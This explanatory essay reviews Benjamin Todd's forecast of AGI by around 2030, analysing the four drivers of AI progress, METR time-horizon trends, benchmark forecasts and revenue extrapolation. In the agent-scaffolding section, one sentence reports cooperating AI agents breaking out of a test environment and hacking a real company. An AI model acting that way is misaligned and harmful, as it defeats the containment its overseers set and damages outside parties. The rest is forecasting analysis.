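# Benjamin Todd's "The case for AGI by 2030" and the four drivers of AI progress

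## What the article argues and how it was revised

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published *The case for AGI by 2030*. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly exist by about 2030, because the main sources of recent progress looked likely to keep working for several more years. AGI has no agreed definition, but Todd meant roughly AI at or above human level at most cognitive tasks. He also argued that the years up to about 2030 are unusually important, because the growth behind that progress cannot last far beyond them.

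Todd cross-posted the essay in April 2025 to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two online forums where people regularly discuss AI forecasting, and recorded an audio version. He updated the text in October 2026, and 80,000 Hours now publishes it as *Will we have AGI by 2030?*.

Todd wrote the article as an up-to-date, accessible primer, and wanted it to be more balanced than *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for near-term AGI. The article opens a guide for newcomers who might want to work on the risks. Todd has written about AGI since 2014 but calls himself a non-expert whose role is to synthesise what experts say. He is open about also wanting to persuade. When a reader asked what the piece was for, he answered that people who want to help need to understand the strategic picture, and that in his experience nothing makes them take AI risk more seriously than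 believing powerful AI might come soon.

Todd identifies four drivers of progress in AI systems. These systems are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text, and "compute" means the calculation used to train or run them. The first driver is pretraining, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. The second is reinforcement learning on reasoning, a later stage in which the model works through problems and its developers adjust it towards the reasoning that reached correct answers. The third is test-time compute, which is compute used while a model is answering rather than during training. The fourth is agent scaffolding, software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop of planning and acting so that it can carry out long tasks.

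Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a method that gets the same result with a third of the computation counts as tripling the hardware. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and it is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Messy work is ill-defined, needs a lot of context, takes a long time and has no quick check of success.

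### The argument

Put as premises, Todd's case runs as follows.

1. The four drivers will keep working until at least 2028.
2. Extending the trends on benchmarks over that period leads to systems that are close to AGI, or that can at least speed up AI research.
3. Compute and the research workforce cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

Therefore either AI becomes good enough by around 2030 to sustain or accelerate its own progress, or progress slows.

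The article's either/or conclusion follows almost entirely from the limit on growth. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years could readily accept it. The early date depends on the extrapolation for its plausibility, and Todd openly says that nobody knows how large the gains will be. Many people have no idea when AGI will come, so they spread the probability evenly over the coming decades. Todd uses the limit on growth to argue against this. He thinks discovery is most likely while compute and research labour are growing fastest, so if AI that can contribute to AI research has not appeared by 2028–2032, its chance of appearing in any later year drops substantially.

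The clause about speeding up research also matters, because AI can get past the limits on growth without being AGI. It has to earn enough to pay for the next round of training, or do enough research to make up for the shortage of new researchers.

### What counts as AGI

In the 2025 article, Todd treated generality as a spectrum. A chess program is at the narrow end, and there is no point at which a system becomes general. He thought it was usually better to forecast specific abilities, because people choose their definition of AGI based on what they expect to transform society. Someone who cares about the pace of AI research will define it by research ability, while someone thinking about the whole economy will require AI that can do real jobs, and probably robots as well.

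Todd preferred to forecast AI that can meaningfully contribute to AI research. He set the threshold at the point where researchers with AI are more than twice as productive as the same team without it. That would be equivalent to doubling the research workforce, which might be enough to start a feedback loop in which better AI is used to produce even better AI.

The date of AGI depends heavily on how it is defined. In March 2025, Todd thought AGI was "basically here already" if it means reasoning better than almost all humans when given an hour. But he thought AI that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than a person might well come later than useful research help, because of a long tail of bottlenecks.

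Surveys show the same sensitivity, and in one a change of wording moved the same people's answers by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace asked thousands of published AI researchers when AI would accomplish every task better or more cheaply than humans. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median answer was a 25% chance by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. When Grace asked instead about automating all occupations, the researchers gave a 20% chance by 2079. Todd finds the gap hard to explain, because occupations are made up of tasks.

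In the 2026 revision, Todd drops the long discussion of definitions and describes AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. This is a harder target than the 2025 version's, which required a system only to match humans at most tasks, so the probabilities in the two versions are not directly comparable.

### The probabilities

The 2025 article had two scenarios. In one, transformative AI arrives by around 2030 and progress continues or accelerates. In the other, progress slows, AI takes over many clearly defined tasks, and the world otherwise looks more or less normal. Todd put the odds at 50:50, but said his estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

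In 2026 Todd describes three scenarios. Assuming no major pause, he gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which transformative AI arrives in the next few years, and 30% to a medium one, in which progress starts to slow after 2029 but AI still reaches that threshold before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including a wait of decades. He adds that each figure can easily move by 25 percentage points.

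The fall from 50% to 40% does not necessarily mean that Todd has grown more doubtful. In 2025 he mentioned AGI in the early 2030s only as a hybrid case and left it out of the two-way split for simplicity, but in 2026 he gave those years their own scenario. The difference is also much smaller than the day-to-day swings in his estimate.

He now also puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. The fast and medium scenarios have a combined probability of 70%, but they count AI with transformative effects, such as a system that automates coding. Todd thinks full AGI could follow such a system within about a year, or take three to ten years.

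Todd argues hardest for a weaker claim, which appears in both versions, that anyone who puts the probability of AGI before 2030 below 10% is overconfident. He argues by analogy that if 30% of experts think a plane will explode and 70% think it will be fine, nobody should conclude that it definitely won't explode. This is a good reason to prepare for AGI, but it gives little evidence about when it will arrive. Todd introduced the audio version, *The Case for AGI by 2030*, by saying that he did not think AGI by then was guaranteed, only that one could make a surprisingly good argument for it. In a June newsletter, 80,000 Hours (2025) told subscribers there was a good chance that AGI would not be here by 2030.

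### Company heads and expert surveys

Todd began the 2025 article by saying that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all recently grown more confident that AGI was near, and then asked whether this was just hype. Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was a weak opening. One argued that company heads almost have to state short timelines because of their investors and their race with one another, and compared them to cryptocurrency executives talking about the future of crypto.

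Another reader suspected that Amodei kept pushing back his deadline, having heard him say two to three years in 2023 and again in 2025. Someone else checked the statements and found that in 2023 Amodei was predicting an AI that would seem like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation, while in 2025 he was predicting a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Todd agreed that the two predictions were not obviously inconsistent, but thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic.

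Todd answered the general complaint by saying that his argument does not rest on these people, since the essay independently examines the evidence for the companies' claim. He would neither defer to company heads nor ignore them, and he thinks they are most worth hearing on specific capabilities due in the next two or three years. He is right about the logic, because removing the quotations leaves all three premises unchanged. In 2026 he kept the opening, added newer quotations, and noted that he thinks the company heads are too optimistic. Todd also has a financial stake. When a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, he said his investments were already heavily exposed to them.

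The harder complaint was that he gave expert opinion more weight when it supported his thesis. He offers specific reasons for giving the sceptical groups little weight. The researchers in Grace's survey gave inconsistent answers and had been too pessimistic before. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code only around 2027. He adds that publishing papers on one kind of algorithm does not make someone good at judging trends across the field. He also cites a survey of 33 superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, who gave a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. They made that forecast in 2022, before ChatGPT and without much knowledge of AI, and their forecasts for the growth of training compute have already proved wrong.

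In the companion review, first published in March 2025 as *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, Todd lists strengths and weaknesses for each group and puts "some weight on all the groups", but he is gentler with the company heads. By his own account they have no forecasting expertise either, and they too have been wrong before. He concludes from the researchers' errors that their numbers deserve scepticism, and from the company heads' errors that progress will be slower than they expect, "but maybe only by a few years". He marks forecasters down for opposite reasons. The superforecasters of 2022 lose credit for knowing too little about AI, while the forecasting site Metaculus and the Samotsvety team lose it for being too interested in the subject.

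The best defence of this tilt came later, in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd scored each group's forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company heads had been only slightly too optimistic. He did the scoring himself. Because it covers short-range predictions, it supports listening to company heads about next year more than about AGI.

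The surveys he discounted were also becoming outdated, as he had suspected. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AI to have a greater impact in spring 2026 than it had expected nine months earlier. On Metaculus, however, the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI each slipped by two years in the year to February 2026, to 2029 and 2033. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video early in 2026 on why so many experts had lengthened their timelines. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that opinion had shifted back towards shorter timelines by the time he published it.

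### What changed in October 2026

The three premises survived the update. Apart from the definition of AGI and the scenarios, the main changes are these.

| Subject | 2025 article | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| How long the drivers last | Until 2028, perhaps until 2032 | Until at least 2028 |
| Projects AI could complete alone if trends hold | Multi-week | Multi-month |
| AI agents | The next stage; they "already work a bit" | The current stage; in 2026 they "started to work a lot" |
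| A further driver of progress | A brief expectation of at least one more within four years | A section of its own, expecting at least one by 2030 |
| Main extrapolations | Ten benchmarks, projected to the end of 2026 | AI revenue, time horizon, and the speed-up of coding inside AI companies |

Todd also revised the reasons for doubt. He dropped the worry that bigger pretraining runs would disappoint, gave more prominence to the possibility that governments deliberately slow AI down, and added the argument that AI cannot learn most jobs until it can keep learning after training.

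The revised article no longer includes a study Todd cited in 2025, in which an AI tool made top materials scientists 80% faster at finding new materials. He had expected many more results like it. A forum reader who worked in the field objected that the tool was a specialised system for generating candidate structures, not a language model, and that the 80% applied only to researchers already in the top tenth. The gain in prototypes was about 20%. Todd replied that this still sounded meaningful.

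Both of them took the data as real. MIT later investigated the paper, asked for its withdrawal, and said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Todd removed the study and explained why in a note. He had used it only to illustrate that AI was already helping scientists, so none of the premises depended on it. The 2026 text instead cites AI that has found hundreds of thousands of stable crystals and produced faster, more accurate weather forecasts.

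## The four drivers and how far each can scale

Todd's first premise is that the four drivers will keep working until at least 2028. This combines four forecasts, and some have held up better than others since March 2025. Developers scaled up pretraining more slowly than he projected, while agents, the driver he was least confident in, began to work well in 2026.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, a network predicts text, and the training program compares each prediction with the real text. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network would have predicted that text slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. More compute makes it possible to use more parameters and more data. Researchers measure progress by the loss, which is how badly the network predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls by a roughly constant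 amount each time compute grows by a given factor, so steady improvement requires exponential growth in compute. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law.

In 2025, Todd assumed that the compute used for leading models was growing 4x a year and that better algorithms were making each unit of compute 3x as effective each year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 12 each year. The table shows the cumulative growth at that rate over the five years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2028, alongside a slower case in which compute only triples each year.

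| Growth over five years | Compute grows 4x a year | Compute grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1,024x | 243x |
| Algorithmic efficiency, at 3x a year | 243x | 243x |
| Effective compute | about 249,000x | about 59,000x |

Todd's figure is 300,000x. The difference is probably due to rounding, because he also describes the efficiency gain as tenfold every two years, which is closer to 3.2x a year and gives about 324,000x. Either way, the increase is about the same as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The 2028 model would use about 1,000 times GPT-4's physical compute, or 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

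The slower column matters because Todd uses both rates in the 2026 text that 80,000 Hours now publishes. He keeps the figures of 300,000x and 2 × 10²⁸ operations, but also writes that training compute will at least triple each year, allowing a model "over 100x bigger than GPT-4". Tripling is consistent with that size, but it cuts the gain in effective compute to about a fifth of the 300,000x figure. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had already put future growth at about 3.5x a year, partly because few companies had released anything much larger than GPT-4.

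Multiplying the two rates also assumes they are independent, and they probably aren't. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes an experiment that replaced an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements behave like this, some of the measured efficiency gain exists only because training runs were growing, and the gain will shrink when runs stop growing.

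In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He also said algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so three years of Todd's projected 4x annual growth would put a leading model at about 1.3 × 10²⁷. Most of that year's Claude models therefore used less than a tenth of the compute he projected. For one of them to match his projected effective compute, efficiency must have improved at least sevenfold a year, more than double the rate he assumed. That is believable, since Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains across all of training is 10x a year, though its range runs from 2x to 50x.

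The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Todd says the leading explanation for why Mythos landed well above the trend is that its pretraining run was significantly larger. Kaplan also still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

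OpenAI's figures show different timing. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would have been expected to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted how little loss fell in the earlier period. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and predicted text little better, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from training after pretraining.

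The steep stretch may reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of compute within months. If so, the new slope won't last. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but allows that it is possible.

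Pretraining clearly still works, which is all the first premise requires. The 12x figure is less well supported, because OpenAI fell behind it for years and Anthropic seems to have advanced with far less physical compute than it implies. The 300,000x figure is better read as a rough guide to how much improvement Todd expects than as a forecast of the size of training runs.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

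Developers have the model write out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to right answers. Before 2023 this mostly failed because each step was so unreliable that long chains of reasoning went wrong, and without right answers developers had nothing to reinforce. In autumn 2024 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4o's base model and got o1, its first reasoning model. Three months later it announced o3, which had roughly ten times as much of this training.

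Correct solutions can also serve as training data. A developer can give a model 100,000 problems, keep the reasoning that led to right answers, and train the next model on it. Todd argues that this is not circular, because checking each answer adds information the model did not have. He thinks this method largely solves the shortage of text that might have halted pretraining.

He based his 2025 projection on how little companies were spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had spent only about $1 million on compute for this stage of training its R1 model, and the largest companies could afford $1 billion. After allowing for better chips, better algorithms and the extra cost of training larger models, he guessed at a 40,000x increase in effective compute between 2024 and 2028, and put a question mark next to the number. In a footnote, he gave a range of 400x to 400,000x.

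Comparisons between OpenAI's models show how much this stage can add. On Anthropic's index of overall capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, although the two had about the same pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

Ord made the main case against the projection in October 2025. He argued that reinforcement learning turns compute into ability very inefficiently, and that it mostly teaches models to make use of longer reasoning, which makes each use of the model more expensive. To separate the gains from better reasoning and longer reasoning, he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet that he took to be its base. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its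 answers and measured how far the base model fell below that line. On a set of hard maths problems, the total gain was 34 percentage points, of which 6 came from reasoning better at the same length and 28 from reasoning up to 30 times longer. The split was 9 and 15 points on graduate-level science questions, and 4 and 45 on a mock version of the AIME, an American maths competition.

Ord then used the charts that OpenAI released with o1 to compare the gains from reinforcement learning with those from longer thinking. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so he estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. He combined this with estimates that 1,000 times more thinking is worth about 100 times more pretraining, the usual increase from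 one GPT generation to the next. On that basis, one generation of progress requires a million times more reinforcement learning.

Ord estimated that companies had already made one increase of that size, and that it had at most doubled their training bills because this stage started at around 1% of the cost. Another would multiply the whole bill by about a million. He expected perhaps one more tenfold step before cheap gains ran out.

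Ord's numbers rely on competition maths and on charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures, and he extends the exchange rate over six orders of magnitude. It is also hard to tell which change caused which gain because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes, heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of one another. Redwood Research disagreed with Ord about the starting point. In May 2025 it guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had already used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, that developers had room for about 30 times more, and that the supply of good training tasks was the bottleneck. The title of its later post, *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, contradicts his conclusion.

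Ord considered only the effect of adding more chips and set aside gains from better methods, so his argument is compatible with the rapid progress of 2026. Anthropic's figure of under 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, so the company did not rely on sheer computing power at this stage either for most of its models.

Todd has since accepted part of the point. In the 2026 revision, he writes that reinforcement learning was a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and is now the majority, so from here it can grow only in line with the total. If it already takes more than half, giving it all the training compute would less than double it. Tripling the total each year for two years would multiply that by nine, for an increase of at most 18x by late 2028. By Ord's exchange rate, this is worth about as much as letting a model think four times longer.

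*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration could be a one-off of this kind, as reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, and may have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The post notes that each company sped up only once, which could mean that Anthropic began large-scale training on reasoning later.

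The method suits maths, coding and hacking, where a program can check the result. Todd expects some of the skill to carry over to other areas, citing an apparent improvement in o1's legal reasoning without explicit training on it. He also thinks AI can grade work in areas such as business strategy, because judging a plan is easier than devising one, though he claims only that the method works there "at least a bit".

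### Test-time compute

A model reasons by producing tokens, fragments of text a little shorter than a word, and using each one as input for the next. Early language models drifted off topic or compounded their mistakes after the equivalent of about a minute's thought. Todd estimated that o1 could usefully produce about 10,000 tokens on a problem, roughly what a person might think through in an hour. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy kept rising as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer, although each further gain required multiplying the compute.

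In 2025 Todd expected models to think for the equivalent of a month, and then a year. By autumn 2026 he could cite OpenAI's models, which produced over 100 billion tokens in solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd counts this as more than a thousand years of human thought. At 10,000 tokens an hour, 100 billion tokens would take about 1,140 years of nonstop thinking.

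The other way to use compute on an answer is to run many attempts in parallel. The simplest method is to have a model solve a problem 1,000 times and take the most common result. If the model is right in 40% of attempts and its mistakes are all different, the right answer will almost certainly win. But if it makes the same mistake in 60% of attempts, running more of them only makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

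Todd's boldest claim about this driver is that paying 100,000 times more per question gives access to abilities that would otherwise be two years away. In his example, an answer that costs $1 in 2028 would cost $100,000 in 2026. He bases this on a 2023 Epoch AI analysis, which he reads as equating 100,000 times more thinking with 1,000 times more training compute. The passage he quotes gives only a factor of 100 in training compute, and only in some cases. At 12x a year, a factor of 100 is a little under two years of progress and a factor of 1,000 is nearly three. Ord equates the factor of 100 with only 1,000 times more thinking. Getting abilities two years early could therefore cost 1,000 to 100,000 times the normal price.

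Even at the lower rate, this is too expensive for everyday questions. Todd means engineering, scientific or business problems whose solutions are worth much more than $1 million. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for thinking every time the model is used. Ord notes that the big developers were already spending more on running models than on training them.

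Developers can recover some of that cost by training on the results. They let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers almost immediately, and then let the new model think for a long time. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at the board game Go within days through essentially this process. Go has rules that determine who won, but on tasks with no way to tell whether longer thinking produced a better answer, each round can pass its errors on to the next.

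### Agent scaffolding

A chatbot stops after it answers, but scaffolding lets the model keep working in a loop. The model makes a plan, uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out the first steps, stores the results in memory and revises the plan. It repeats this until it reaches its goal or determines that it can't.

Todd uses a calculation to explain why agents might improve suddenly. Booking a hotel takes perhaps 20 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 99% per step, the probability rises to 82%, so a modest gain in reliability makes a useless agent useful. An agent at 99% can also complete a 200-step task about as often as an agent at 90% completes a 20-step one.

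The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that any failure ends the task. Real agents can notice an error and try again. If an agent with 90% reliability corrected half its mistakes, it would finish 36% of the time instead of 12%. Failures also cluster. An agent that fails on one site but works perfectly on the others may have the same average reliability per step and still finish most of its bookings. Both effects make the jump less abrupt than it is in Todd's calculation, though his basic point about reliability still holds.

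In 2025 Todd called agency "the most uncertain of the four drivers". There were no great benchmarks for it, and he thought that making agents really work might take a more fundamental breakthrough. Redwood Research said in May 2025 that scaffolding software had so far yielded "extremely minimal gains" in autonomous software engineering. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought that useful agents were a decade away. Two months later he tried newer ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By early 2026 many software engineers thought coding agents were reliable enough to be extremely useful. Developers have since trained agents to cooperate, and teams of thousands now work together, in one case to break out of a test environment and hack a real company.

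Better scaffolding explains only part of this. Todd also credits stronger reasoning models and reinforcement learning on the tasks agents perform, much of it in virtual environments. He says that building better environments has been a major source of recent progress. The fourth driver has succeeded largely because the second one did. Agents remain much less dependable on long or messy work, which limits how many jobs they can take over.

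### Shared compute and the next driver

In 2025 Todd listed the drivers in a table, with gains of 300,000x for pretraining, 40,000x for reinforcement learning and 100,000x for thinking time on valuable tasks. These gains may not all arrive together, because they draw on the same chips. Todd says in his footnotes that the pretraining figure may slip if companies spend the compute elsewhere. In 2026 he worded the forecast more carefully, saying that by 2028 a company could train a model over 100 times bigger than GPT-4 *or* do 100 times more reinforcement learning than o1 received. He thinks the growth of total compute is much easier to predict than how it will be divided.

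Because the four drivers share compute, a company can move it to whichever driver is producing the most progress. OpenAI made good progress with reasoning while its pretraining did not advance. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. But a chip shortage would hurt all four drivers at once, so having four offers no protection against the limits on growth Todd expects around 2030.

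Todd also counts on a driver that nobody has identified yet. He expects at least one to emerge by 2030 because he thinks something similar has happened every one or two years, as when reasoning models took over after pretraining seemed to falter in 2024, with deeper advances such as the transformer coming about once a decade. He thinks the most likely candidates are methods that let models learn from small amounts of data or keep learning after training.

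This is an induction from four cases: training on human ratings, step-by-step reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, and basic scaffolding. Todd picked them out after they had worked, and someone who grouped them differently would get a different rate. He explains the pattern by saying that researchers can see when a method is running into diminishing returns and start looking for another. Kaplan's evidence that algorithms have recently contributed more to progress than compute gives this explanation some support. But it depends on compute and research talent continuing to grow, so a new driver becomes less likely around 2030, when the old ones would most need replacing.

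## From benchmark trends to AGI

Todd's second premise uses growth in the drivers to forecast what AI will be able to do. He reasons that if the inputs keep growing as fast as before, benchmark results should keep improving as fast as before, so he extends the trends rather than calculating how much ability a given amount of compute will produce. The trends lead to AGI only if they continue and a system that reaches the projected scores can do most real cognitive work. They have continued or sped up since March 2025, but it is much less clear that the scores measure the ability to do that work.

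### How METR measures time horizon

The most important trend comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold, takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals as they attempted most of the tasks. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

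A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For each model, METR fits this curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period, horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months.

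According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of success therefore varied from task to task, and running it again would help with only some of its failures.

A model's time horizon is shorter when it has to be more reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. On the same curve, a 95% horizon would be about 30 times shorter than a 50% horizon, so a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour. METR has too few tasks to check the 95% estimate directly.

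### Which trend to extend

In the 2025 article, Todd started from AI that could do 30-minute tasks at the end of 2024. If task length doubled every seven months, it would double 3.4 times over the next two years and reach about 5 hours, though Todd projected 6 hours. But progress seemed to have sped up in 2024. If task length doubled every four months, it would double six times over the same period and reach 32 hours.

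By September 2026 the measured horizon was over 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. The slower trend would have reached 4 hours by then, and the faster one 19. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it lacked hard enough tasks. It had also added no new models to the chart since May. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

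The choice of trend matters just as much for the years ahead. In the 2026 revision, Todd extends the 80% horizon to month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two after that. A working month is 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings from 3 hours. The horizon would reach a month in August 2028 at the faster rate or early 2030 at the slower one, and a year in late 2029 or early 2032.

Measurement errors matter less than this choice. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that would move the forecast by only about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The check could not rule out bias from METR giving the harder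 tasks to more skilled people.

Task selection has had a larger effect. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. In March, METR (2026) said that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as fewer tasks remained that models could fail.

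The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so much of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was within the easier range. Todd's starting point of 30 minutes is where that range ends, so the growth since then reflects a larger gain in ability than it appears to on the chart.

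### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares the 2025 article's projections with later results from Todd, Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey, and the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Todd's projection for end of 2026 | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 25% | 50% to saturated | 94%, September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 9% | 40% to saturated | 44.7%, spring 2026 |
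| SWE-bench Verified (real software fixes) | 70% | Saturated | 80.9%, end of 2025 |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | Better than experts given 2 hours | Better than experts given 10–100 hours | 1.13, where 1 is the expert baseline, end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 50% | 30 minutes | 6 hours | Over 16 hours, September 2026 |

Todd judges that about three of his projections were on track and three or four were too slow. Several of the projections were wide ranges, which makes them hard to score.

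Todd made more precise forecasts in August 2025, when he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before then. Both forecasts were higher than those of most experts and superforecasters. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, predicting 6 hours by the end of 2026, when most of the panel expected 3. AI reached 3 hours in April 2026.

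Todd's largest miss was in maths, where he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. AI researchers had been even further off, with a median forecast of about 2054 for such a result in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Todd had expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights, but in maths the gap turned out to be small.

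He gives two reasons for his errors. One is that he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one, because he didn't know whether the faster one would last. This doesn't explain his time-horizon projection, which was barely above the old trend. The midpoint of the two trends on a log scale would have been about 13 hours.

The other is that he treated steady progress as adding a fixed number of points, when it was closer to multiplying the score by a fixed factor, so that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. This correction is useful at low scores but can't hold near the top, since a score of 60% can't double.

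People who followed AI closely did better than Todd's results suggest. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter. Their median forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a little too high for SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low for a cybersecurity benchmark. Those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. This weakens the second premise, because someone can extrapolate benchmarks correctly and still expect AGI to take a long time.

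### Extrapolating revenue

In the 2026 revision on the 80,000 Hours site, Todd starts instead from revenue, which he thinks is the hardest measure to game because companies won't keep paying for models that don't help them. Frontier AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year, and their revenue had more than tripled annually since 2022. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $10 trillion around 2030.

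Todd argues that systems earning that much would be close to AGI, meaning they could do most remote work. He calls the threshold an order-of-magnitude guess. It is just under 10% of world GDP, while he puts white-collar wages at about 25%.

Revenue has beaten most forecasts so far. Epoch AI's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd notes that growth was even faster in 2026, at 5.5x a year up to September. At that rate, annual revenue would reach $10 trillion in under three years.

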